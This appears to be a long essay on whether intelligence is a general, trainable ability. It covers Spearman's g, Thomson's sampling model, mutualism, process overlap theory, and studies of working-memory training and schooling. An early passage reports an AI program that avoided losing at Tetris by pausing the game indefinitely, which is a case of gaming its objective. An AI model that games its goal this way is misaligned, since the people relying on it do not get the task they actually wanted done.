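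Hasselberger and Lott give the example of a man who makes excellent omelettes and goes on making them while his house burns down. He may know all about eggs, and even about fires, but he fails to see that the omelette no longer matters. They call the ability he lacks "holistic practical awareness". It covers people's continuing projects, such as bringing up a child or saving for retirement, as well as their immediate surroundings. Most people use it constantly and without deliberation, for example when they see that it would be a good afternoon to take their grandmother for a walk.

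Hasselberger and Lott argue that nobody could produce the ability to judge what a situation calls for just by adding more skills. A program that could play chess, recognise objects and search documents would still have to judge which of these to do, as someone has to choose between the tools on a Swiss Army knife.

This judgement may itself be a skill. Hasselberger and Lott contrast it with success at narrow tasks, where the agent knows from the start what success would be. But they also discuss broad tasks, such as giving a good party or being a good father, where part of the task is deciding what would count as doing it well. The broadest task is living a worthwhile life, which nobody could do well without engaging intelligently in many other activities. Tsai could therefore accept their distinction and say that wisdom is skill at this broadest task. He would still have to explain how people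 get feedback on how well they do it.

Hasselberger and Lott's examples from AI are mostly programs that play games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, would keep playing if the building caught fire. Another program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Hasselberger and Lott conclude that such systems complete tasks but do not engage in activities, and that research on human-level AI should really aim for wise machines. They take no position on whether anyone could build one.

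We can learn little about AI systems in general from these examples. AlphaZero receives information only about the game, so it can't find out about a fire. A person in a sealed room might keep playing too. Language models are a harder case, because they can answer that one should leave a burning kitchen. But giving that answer when asked is easier than noticing, in the middle of a long task, that something more important has come up.

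Hasselberger and Lott also argue that developers could not first build a human-level AI without any particular values and then give it the right ones, because acting intelligently already involves treating some things as good and others as bad. At most, this shows that an intelligent agent needs some values, which could be bad ones. The head of a crime family may know when to leave a burning restaurant, whom to help out first, and which of his plans can wait until tomorrow. Hasselberger and Lott could reply that he isn't wise because he is wrong about what matters in life, and Aristotle would agree. But he still has a great deal of common sense, and a machine could have just as much while pursuing equally bad goals.

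## From correlated test scores to a general ability

The best-known argument for a general ability starts from test scores and needs no definition of intelligence. People who know many words tend to be better than average at continuing number series, doing jigsaws and repeating strings of digits, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, because all the correlations among the tests are positive. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have replicated it many times in different cultures and populations. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

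### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's intelligence with how finely they could distinguish musical tones, shades of grey and weights. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he judged intelligence by the boys' places in classics, French, English and mathematics, corrected for age. At a village school in Berkshire, he used other people's rankings of the children's cleverness and common sense.

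The correlations at the preparatory school formed an orderly pattern, which Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics correlated most strongly with everything else, and the other subjects followed in nearly the same order whatever he compared them with. Even musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (.63) than with telling tones apart (.40).

Among the 24 oldest village children, the average correlation between intelligence and the three kinds of discrimination was only .38. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered this figure, and he worked out a correction that raised it to about 1. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated at .52. When he corrected for the inconsistency of each person's shooting, the correlation rose to 1.00, as expected, since both had aimed at the same bands.

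A child who hears better than she sees may have two different abilities, but Spearman's correction treated such differences as errors in measuring a single power of discrimination. The comparison with shooting is therefore not quite fair, because a marksman's misses are errors.

Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets matter because a group of functions might not be a single ability.

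### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation became a model in which every test score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \, g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, $g_i$ is that person's level of the general factor, and $s_{ij}$ is the specific part, which includes luck on the day. The loading $\lambda_j$ shows how strongly the test depends on the general factor. If scores and $g$ each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the square of the loading is the share of the variance in scores associated with $g$.

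The specific parts have nothing to do with one another, so two tests correlate only because both depend on $g$. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of .8, number series .7, jigsaws .6 and memory for digits .5. The model then predicts these correlations:

| | Number series | Jigsaws | Memory for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | .56 | .48 | .40 |
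| **Number series** | | .42 | .35 |
| **Jigsaws** | | | .30 |

Factor analysis works in the opposite direction. It starts with the correlations and looks for the loadings that reproduce them best.

We can also check whether a single factor is enough to explain the correlations. We can split four tests into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If the model is right, the three products are equal, because each is the product of all four loadings. In the table, .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42 all equal .168. For the four school subjects in Spearman's data, the products are about .53, .52 and .47, which are fairly close for a small group of boys.

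In a broad modern test battery, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. In the example above it accounts for about 44%, the average of the four squared loadings. The figure depends on which tests are included, and would be much higher for a battery of ten vocabulary tests. Most psychologists now also put narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, below the general factor.

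The factor is general only across the kinds of test in the battery. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled for miles across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey most of their teachers would not have survived. Sternberg also reports that practical and academic intelligence correlate only very weakly, even in the United States. If test batteries included more practical tasks, the general factor might well be weaker.

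### Passing Spearman's test without a general factor

Quite early, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson attacked the argument for the idea that general intelligence is a stable, hidden trait that gives rise to test scores. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) overlook him when they write, in *Network Psychometrics in Action*, that this idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to imitate a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy, he and his students threw 145 dice, and each test score was the total of certain dice. Thirty-six of the dice counted towards several tests each, but never more than five, and the rest counted towards only one, so Thomson knew that no general factor was present. Yet the scores passed the test that Spearman then used to detect one. A value of 1 on Spearman's measure indicated a perfect hierarchy,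 and the dice gave an average of 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version.

Spearman objected that Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. Thomson replied that such arrangements were possible, so passing the test could not prove that a general factor existed. He concluded only that the correlations left open whether general ability was real.

His later work, which he summarised in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951), made the objection much stronger by leaving the overlaps to chance. Suppose that the mind contains a large number $N$ of small, independent elements. Thomson called them "bonds" and did not commit himself to what they were. Each varies from person to person by the same amount, $v$ (its variance), and a score on a test is the sum of the elements the test uses. The argument then runs as follows:

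1. Test A uses a share $p$ of the elements, so it uses $pN$ of them, and its scores have a variance of $pNv$.
2. Test B uses a share $q$, so its scores have a variance of $qNv$.
3. If each test draws its elements at random, a share $p$ of test B's elements will, on average, also belong to test A. The tests then have $pqN$ elements in common.
4. Only the common elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance of the two tests is $pqNv$.
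5. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

$$r_{AB} = \frac{pqNv}{\sqrt{pNv \times qNv}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

For example, if two tests each draw 60 of 100 elements at random, they share 36 on average. The correlation is then 36 divided by 60, or .6. In any one draw they might share 33 or 40, but with thousands of elements, chance makes very little difference.

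This result has the same form as the one-factor model, since $\sqrt{pq}$ is $\sqrt{p}$ times $\sqrt{q}$. A test that uses a share $p$ of the elements has the same expected correlations as a test with a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a general factor. If vocabulary uses 64% of the elements, number series 49%, jigsaws 36% and memory for digits 25%, the expected correlations are those in the table above. The three products are equal again, so the tests satisfy Spearman's criterion even though no single cause produces the correlations.

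*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a statistician's online note, concludes that correlations alone cannot distinguish Thomson's model from a factor model, but suggests that other features of the data might.

A defender of Ryle needs to explain why some people do a great many things stupidly, and Thomson's model could help. These people might lack many small elements that most activities use, rather than one general faculty.

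### Is this general ability under another name?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman. He argues that if any of Thomson's elements can contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability. In his view, Thomson divides *g* into parts but doesn't explain why anything should help with so many different tests.

Tredoux is right that the model contains something very like *g*. If we add up all of a person's elements, a test that uses a share $p$ of them correlates with the total at $\sqrt{p}$, which is also the test's loading on *g*. People with a higher total will do better, on average, on every test. But the total is only a sum, like the combined value of a household's house, pension and jewellery, and it doesn't cause the scores. Education or illness could change some elements without changing the others, whereas a change in a single common cause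 would affect every test that depends on it.

His other criticisms are harder to answer. A person solving a problem does not draw mental resources at random, and has to use them in the right order. Thomson also does not explain why some tests use more elements than others. Spearman had already complained that a high correlation would require each test to use nearly the whole mind. To get a correlation of .75, two equally demanding tests would each have to use three quarters of the elements. Thomson answered that similar tests may draw on a smaller pool, such as the simpler patterns of activity that a brain can form. This is reasonable, but if we can choose a new pool whenever a correlation is too high, the model predicts very little. Tredoux reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, thought the model too vague to refute directly.

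The objection to Spearman's inference holds as long as many causes could produce the pattern he attributed to one, even if Thomson's model is false.

### Abilities that help one another grow

On Thomson's account, tests correlate because they share parts. Han van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that abilities with no parts in common could also become correlated if they helped one another develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words. The researchers called this mutualism, a term from biology for relationships between species that benefit both.

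They borrowed their equation from models of animal populations:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i \left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} \, \frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

The left side is how fast ability $i$ is growing, and $x_i$ is its present level. $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help, $a_i$ determines its speed of growth, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

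$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} \, x_j$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other, so that a child's final level in one equals her limit for it without that help plus 0.3 times her final level in the other. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 14.3 in each. If her limit for vocabulary were 20 instead, she would reach 25.3 in vocabulary and 17.6 in reasoning, although her limit for reasoning was the same. Across many children whose two limits vary equally but are uncorrelated, the final levels would correlate at .55. With more abilities helping one another in this way, all the correlations would be positive, and factor analysis could find a general factor that caused none of those correlations.

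Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this idea in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start improved more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results better than a model with a single general factor or one based on investment theory, which holds that reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve their reasoning. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

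This is better evidence than correlations from one occasion, because it concerns how abilities change. But the children were not randomly assigned to have larger vocabularies, so parents who read to their children and play puzzle games with them might produce both the early vocabulary and the later gains in reasoning.

### Tests that share bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, offered an account closer to Thomson's. They think each test item requires several mental processes. Some are specialised, such as recognising words or rotating shapes in the mind. Others are executive processes, which control attention, keep track of a goal and suppress distractions. Tests of all kinds use executive processes, though not always the same ones, so people's scores on different tests correlate even if no single process is used in all of them.

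In Thomson's model, a person can make up for a weak element with a strong one, because the elements add up. Kovacs and Conway deny that verbal knowledge can make up for a failure of attention. Knowing all the words doesn't help a pupil who has lost track of the question. Suppose a pupil has a 90% chance of understanding the words in an item and a 50% chance of keeping the question in mind. If she needs both and the two are independent, her chance of getting the item right is 45%. Perfect verbal knowledge would raise that only to 50%, but a 90% chance of keeping the question in mind would raise it to 81%.

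Differences in executive processes could explain why many studies find that test scores correlate more strongly among people with lower scores. Weak executive processes would limit a person on nearly every test. In people with strong executive processes, performance would depend more on specialised strengths, which differ from test to test.

Kovacs and Conway's theory seems more plausible than random sampling because it explains which processes overlap and why they matter so much. It is also closer to the idea of a general ability, since attention and the ability to keep a goal in mind are general-purpose faculties, and a person who was good at all such faculties would have an advantage in almost every activity. Unlike Spearman, Kovacs and Conway think that there are several of these faculties and that *g* is not one of them.

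### Evidence for a single cause

Defenders of a causal *g* can point to more than the positive manifold. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (*Just One g*, 2004) gave 436 adults three different test batteries and calculated a general factor from each. The three factors correlated at .99 or above, so the general factor hardly depends on which battery a psychologist uses. But Thomson's model also predicts this result, because two large batteries would each draw on most of the same elements, and both would give a good estimate of the total.

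Genetic studies also find a broad influence. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) examined DNA and scores on seven cognitive tests, mostly from a large British health study. They estimated that a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in the scores. This is hard to explain if each ability has separate causes and the abilities never interact. Mutualism could explain it, because a gene that directly affects only vocabulary would eventually affect reasoning too if vocabulary helps reasoning grow. Thomson's theory could also explain it if the same genes affect elements that many tests use.

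The best evidence for a general ability may come from very simple tasks. Deary, Der and Ford (2001) measured the reaction times of 900 Scottish adults in their fifties. Those who pressed a button faster when a signal appeared tended to score higher on an intelligence test, with a correlation of about .3. The correlation was about .5 when they had to choose between four buttons. Tredoux reports that the psychologist Hans Eysenck considered such findings a serious difficulty for Thomson's theory. If the intelligence test used 60% of the mind's elements, a correlation of .3 would mean that pressing a single button used 15% of them, which seems a lot. It is also not obvious how pressing a button quickly could help someone learn words.

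A single cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, would easily explain this result. Process overlap theory can explain it too, since even pressing a button requires people to keep their attention on the task. A correlation of .3 corresponds to only 9% of the variation in scores, so other causes could explain most of the variation.

The evidence suggests that some influences on mental performance are very broad, but it doesn't show that there is only one. Genes, health, attention and schooling could each affect scores on nearly every test, and gains in one ability could also lead to gains in others.

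### Causes and summaries

The disagreement is partly about whether a factor causes test scores or only summarizes them. It might be like a virus that causes a fever, a cough and a headache, where getting rid of the virus would end all three. Or it might be like a cost-of-living index, which goes up when the prices of bread, rent and fuel rise but doesn't cause them to rise. Tredoux quotes a 1950 passage in which Thomson compared factors to such an index, though Thomson allowed that *g* might still be useful and influence people's lives.

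van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that if mutualism is true, *g* is an index and has no causal role. Looking for the gene or brain region behind it would then be useless. That seems right about *g* itself, but researchers could still look for the causes of the abilities it summarises, and some of these causes might be broad.

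Intelligence tests predict success at school and at work, but this doesn't show that *g* is a cause, because an index can also predict well. A family's total wealth, for example, is only a sum, yet it helps predict whether the children will go to university.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguished how people differ from what happens within any one of them. A factor analysis of many people's scores describes only the differences. If fifty delivery vans had identical engines but some carried heavier loads, those vans would be slower on every road. A factor analysis of the vans' times would find a general factor, the weight of the load. It would not find the engine, although the engine moves every van, because the engines don't differ.

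Similarly, Nora may score higher than Tom because she has more of whatever *g* represents, even if *g* is not a part of her mind that solves the puzzles. The mental processes that make reasoning possible might differ so little between healthy people that they would hardly show up in a factor analysis. To find out whether Nora's own abilities rise and fall together, psychologists would have to test her many times. Her vocabulary might grow over twenty years while her memory for digits declined. One number could then describe how she compares with other people her age but poorly describe how she has changed.

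van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, point out that psychologists have long studied these two subjects separately, with one group looking for the general mechanisms of thought and another measuring differences between people. They want models of development that explain both, and mutualism is an attempt at one.

### What training one ability would do

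The four accounts agree about a table of correlations, but they differ about what should happen if Tom practises number series for a year.

| Account | What the general factor is | What happens to Tom's other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor model | A cause of all the scores | Nothing, unless practice raises *g* itself, in which case they all improve |
| Thomson's elements | The total of many small elements | They improve at once, so far as they use the elements that practice improved |
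| Mutualism | A summary of abilities that helped one another grow | They improve gradually, if the effect of practice lasts |
| Process overlap theory | A summary of scores that depend on overlapping processes | Little, unless practice improves an executive process |

Under the one-factor model, with the loadings used earlier, an increase of half a standard deviation in *g* would raise vocabulary scores by .40 of a standard deviation, jigsaw scores by .30 and memory for digits by .25. If Tom improved a great deal at jigsaws and not at all at vocabulary, something other than *g* must have changed. The model doesn't predict whether practice can raise *g*, which might be as trainable as physical fitness or as fixed as adult height.

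Thomson's model seems to predict more transfer. If two tests each use 60 of 100 elements and practice improves ten of those that the first test uses, the second test will also use about six of them, so scores on it should rise about 60% as much as scores on the first. But some elements may be inborn and impossible to improve, and practice may teach Tom a trick that works only on number series.

Mutualism is also compatible with training gains that fade. In the example with two abilities, suppose that training raises a child's vocabulary from 14.3 to 20 but leaves her limit at 10. Her reasoning will improve a little for a while, and then both will return to 14.3. Only training that raised the limit, or made one ability more helpful to the other, would have a lasting effect. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that an ability need not influence all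 the others, and that the influence may go in only one direction. For example, vocabulary might help reasoning a good deal while memory for digits helps neither.

So psychologists could not distinguish these accounts with a training experiment that tested only number series, since Tom would get better at number series under any of them. They would have to test several dissimilar abilities, both right after the training and a year or more later.

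## Whether practice and schooling raise general intelligence in people

Schools long taught as if practice in one subject improved the mind for all the others. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, Latin grammar and geometry strengthen faculties such as memory and reasoning, which pupils can then use on anything. So a boy who will never need Latin should make a better lawyer or shopkeeper for having learned it. This doctrine is an early form of the view that general intelligence is a trainable skill, and psychologists can test it by looking for transfer, which is improvement on tasks people haven't practiced.

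### Guessing areas and learning Latin

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested the doctrine with very narrow tasks. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they were much more accurate. Their guesses for other shapes usually improved less, and some people's did not improve at all. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and took tests of marking other words before and after.

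Even skill at judging the area of rectangles was uneven. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for those of 42. One such gap could easily be luck, but most of the series that Thorndike and Woodworth checked had too many large gaps for luck to explain.

They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only if the two have elements in common. For example, someone who discovers that she usually guesses too low can add a little to every guess, which helps with triangles as well as rectangles. They thought "attention" was only a collective name for many separate tendencies to attend to particular things, which is very close to the activity view.

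The experiments were small and had no comparison group of people who took the tests without training. Thorndike and Woodworth also set a high standard when they stressed that practice rarely improved two tasks equally, since running makes people fitter even though it improves their swimming less than their running. They acknowledged that they had measured only how well people did the other tasks, not how quickly they learned them. Practice might have made people quicker to learn those tasks without making them any better at first, and a defender of the aptitude view would want to know whether it did.

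Thorndike later studied school subjects directly in *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), which compared the scores of more than 8,500 American pupils on reasoning tests taken a year apart. Pupils who had studied Latin or geometry gained hardly more than those who had studied practical subjects such as bookkeeping. The pupils with the highest initial scores gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike suggested that Latin seemed to produce good thinkers because pupils who already reasoned well had chosen to study it.

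Latin may not even be the best preparation for other languages. *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (Haag and Stern, 2003) compared German university students taking a Spanish course. Those who had learned French at school made fewer grammatical mistakes than those who had learned Latin. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this, because French grammar has more in common with Spanish grammar than Latin grammar does.

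### What experts learn

A chess master who sees a position from a real game for five or ten seconds can put nearly all the pieces back in place, while a beginner can replace three or four. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon found that the master's advantage depends on how the pieces are arranged, not on an excellent memory in general. When they arranged the pieces at random, masters did as badly as everyone else, as Chase and Ericsson report in *Skill and Working Memory* (1982). Chase and Simon explained that a master recognises familiar patterns and remembers several pieces as one unit, as a reader remembers a word without memorising its letters.

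Chase and Ericsson describe another experiment that supports the same point without comparing experts with beginners. Go and gomoku use the same board and stones, but go players try to surround their opponent's stones, while gomoku players try to get five in a row. Researchers taught people both games, then showed them two positions, one presented as go and the other as gomoku. The positions were identical except that one was turned by 90 degrees and had its colours swapped. When people thought they were looking at go, they remembered the patterns that matter in go nearly twice as well as those that matter in gomoku. The reverse was true when they thought they were looking at gomoku.

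Later researchers found that experts do have some advantage with random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996) found it in chess, and Sala and Gobet found it in other fields in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*. The average correlation between expertise and memory for random material was .41. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes the advantage as small but robust, and explains that a few familiar patterns appear by chance even on a shuffled board. So the master still relies on knowledge of chess, which wouldn't help with remembering a shopping list.

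*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student, SF, who practised repeating random digits in order after hearing them at a rate of one per second. At first he could recall about seven, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could recall 79.

For four days he made little progress and thought he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped above ten. SF was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to remember digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He remembered groups that couldn't be times as ages, so 896 was a very old man of 89.6. He also learned to arrange these groups in a hierarchy to recall them in order. Another volunteer, who coded digits as dates and times of day but didn't develop such a hierarchy,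 never got beyond about 18 digits.

Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by choosing which digits SF had to recall. When none of the digits could form running times, his span fell by about a fifth, and when all of them could, it rose by over a quarter. His span for consonants had not increased. He still held only three or four units in mind at once, but each now contained several digits. Another good runner, DD, learned SF's system and reached a span of 68 digits.

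SF had met all of Pavese's conditions for acquiring a skill, but practice had not improved SF's memory in general. Some memory skills are broader. Stage performers use techniques that work for words and names as well as numbers, such as imagining each item at a different place along a familiar route. The range of a memory skill seems to depend on what the learner's method applies to.

Nora's friend, who said that chess had trained her mind, might reply that chess involves far more thinking than repeating digits. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of chess lessons in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* They randomly chose which of 100 English primary schools would give a class of nine- and ten-year-olds about 30 hours of lessons. A year later, the children who had learned chess did no better in mathematics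 than the others. The trial gives schools no reason to teach chess for the sake of mathematics, but it doesn't show what a lifetime of chess would do, because 30 hours is very little compared with Nora's years of play.

### Training working memory

SF's practice didn't increase the amount he could hold in mind, but other exercises might. Working memory is the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, as people do when they add up a bill without writing anything down. People with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. If it limits many kinds of thinking, as process overlap theory suggests, increasing it should improve those kinds of thinking.

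In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a memory task raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that require little prior knowledge. In the task, called the dual n-back, participants saw a square somewhere on a screen and heard a letter every three seconds, and had to say whether the square's position or the letter matched that of two steps earlier. When they did well, they had to compare with three steps earlier, then four, and so on. They practised for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days. Afterwards, they improved more on a test of pattern puzzles than people who took the test twice without training, and those who trained for more days improved more.

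If this is right, a few hours of practice on a game can make people better at reasoning in general. But David Moody pointed out in 2009 that Jaeggi and colleagues had given most participants far less time for the puzzles than usual, so few people would have reached the difficult ones. The group that trained for the fewest days also took a different test from the others, which makes it hard to tell whether longer training helped more.

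Thomas Redick and colleagues ran a stricter experiment, reported in *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement after Working Memory Training* (2013). One group practised the dual n-back, a second practised searching for a particular shape among others, and a third did no training. Both trained groups completed 20 sessions, and their tasks became harder as they improved. All three groups took 17 tests of reasoning, memory, knowledge, speed and multitasking. Both trained groups improved a great deal at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the tests.

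One experiment of this size could miss a small effect, so researchers pooled the results of many, but they still disagreed. *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (2013), by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, pooled 23 studies and found short-term gains on similar memory tasks but no convincing gains elsewhere. Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found that fluid intelligence improved by 0.24 of a standard deviation, or three to four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) then reviewed 87 publications and found no convincing evidence of far transfer when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. Sala and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses, and *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) treats their work as the best summary of the field. They found that working-memory training improves performance on related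 memory tasks, but that far transfer was practically zero after they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

More recent reviews have mostly confirmed the near transfer. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combined 52 comparisons with 3,737 participants and found that people who had trained did 0.18 of a standard deviation better on memory tests that did not closely resemble the training. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024), which pooled six meta-analyses, also found a small improvement in working memory. But these gains are on memory tasks, and if reasoning depends only partly on working memory, a small gain in working memory would produce an even smaller gain in reasoning.

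Results from individual experiments still conflict. *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* (2024) found no near or far transfer from 12 sessions with an n-back task. A small pilot study, *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* (2025), found no improvement in fluid intelligence. But *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports that six training sessions improved children's exact arithmetic, though not their ability to estimate answers. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who had practised several kinds of mental control became better than a control group at remembering to do things they had planned, such as buying pens on the next trip to the shops.

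The arithmetic result needs repeating, because each group had only about 30 children. But both positive results would make sense to Thorndike and Woodworth, because the gains are in tasks that use what people practised, rather than in thinking generally. Exact addition requires people to remember the digit they are carrying, and acting on an intention requires them to keep it in mind.

### Why the comparison group matters

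Much of the dispute over far transfer is about what the control group did between tests. People usually do better the second time they take a test, even without training, so every experiment needs a control group. A *passive* control group takes the tests twice and does nothing in between, while an *active* control group spends the time on another task that shouldn't improve the ability in question.

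Suppose a training group gains six points on a reasoning test. A passive control group gains three, simply from having seen that kind of test before. An active control group gains five, because its members also visited the laboratory every day, expected to improve and tried harder the second time. The training seems to add three points compared with the passive group, but only one compared with the active group.

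Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues showed in *Placebo Effects in Cognitive Training* (2016) that expectations could affect reasoning scores after brain training. They recruited students with two flyers. One advertised a study of brain training that could improve intelligence, and the other offered only course credit. Everyone then did the same hour of training. Those who had answered the first flyer improved on reasoning tests by the equivalent of five to ten IQ points, and the others didn't improve. However, the students chose which flyer to answer, so the first may have attracted people who were more eager to do well.

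An active control group can also hide a real benefit of training. If searching for shapes and the n-back both improve people's concentration, comparing the two would not show the improvement. This can't explain the results of Redick and colleagues, because their passive group did just as well as the two trained groups.

In *Can we enhance working memory?*, the gains on memory tasks were about the same whichever type of control group researchers used, which suggests that these gains are mostly real. Far transfer to reasoning is more doubtful, since much of the evidence for it came from experiments with passive control groups.

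### What a year of school does

Researchers don't randomly assign children to attend school or stay home. Simply comparing people with more and less education can't show whether schooling raises intelligence, because children who score highly tend to stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, therefore collected studies that used one of three methods to address this problem, covering over 600,000 people in total.

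| Design | What researchers compare | Gain per extra year | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People who had the same score before some of them got more education | 1.2 IQ points | 63 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who didn't | 2.1 IQ points | 48 |
| Birthday cut-off | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 IQ points | 10 |

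The most convincing example of the second design comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Districts made the change at different times between 1955 and 1972, for reasons that had little to do with how intelligent the local children were. Nearly all young men took an intelligence test when they were called up for military service. Men who stayed in school longer because of the change scored about 3.7 points higher for each extra year.

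The third design uses the cut-off date for starting school. If the cut-off is 1 September, a girl born on 31 August may start a year before a boy born the next day. At ten, they differ in age by a day, but she has had an extra year of school. In practice, researchers compare whole classes and use the age differences within each class to estimate how much of the gain is due to age alone. In one such study of 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

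Each design has weaknesses. The change in the law affected only young people who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, and an extra year might have had a different effect on those who wanted to stay on anyway. The cut-off design assumes that scores would have continued to rise with age at the same rate. Its estimate is also large partly because some of the tests covered things that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests but 3.8 on the others.

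The first design is the weakest because it relies on an earlier test, which may misstate people's ability. Suppose Ann and Ben both score 110 at the age of eleven, but Ann was ill that day and would normally score 115, while Ben was lucky and would normally score 105. Ann is more likely to go to university, and she will probably do better on another test at fifty even if university teaches her nothing useful for it. A researcher who thinks they started level will attribute the difference to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that this is a serious flaw in the evidence on higher education, and finds a smaller effect after accounting for it. The other two designs don't have this problem.

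A different method gives a similar answer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer education as a substitute for random assignment, and estimates a gain of 2.4 IQ points (0.16 standard deviations) per year of education. It also finds that higher intelligence leads people to stay in education longer. These estimates can be wrong if the variants affect test scores other than through education.

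Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found little sign that journals had exaggerated the effect by publishing only positive results. Correcting for this possibility lowered the three estimates to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points. The size of the gain varies between designs, but there is a gain in all of them. We can't multiply it by the number of years people spend at school, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no good study of whether the gains add up, and later years may well add less than earlier ones.

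### Which scores rise, and for how long

A rise in IQ could mean that schooling has improved something general, or only that it has improved several of the things the tests measure. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because most of the studies in their meta-analysis reported separate test scores. They found gains on tests of fluid abilities as well as on tests of knowledge, but they defined fluid abilities broadly. In the birthday cut-off studies, they counted 67 of the 86 results as fluid and 38 as measures of taught material, so they must have counted at least 19 as both.

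Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age eleven in 1947. At about seventy, they took ten tests, including the original one. Ritchie and colleagues compared three models of how education affects test scores. In the first, education raises the general factor, which raises all the scores. In the second, it raises the general factor and also affects some tests directly. In the third, it affects particular tests directly but doesn't affect the general factor.

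If schooling raises general intelligence, scores should rise most on the tests that depend most on the general factor. If schooling instead improves the particular skills pupils practise, the gains needn't follow this pattern.

All three models fitted the data well, but the third fitted best. In it, education was associated with higher scores decades later on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering a story. It had no detectable effect on the other three: repeating digits backwards, putting jumbled letters and numbers in order, and remembering a sequence of locations. These three test short-term or working memory, which brain training tries to improve.

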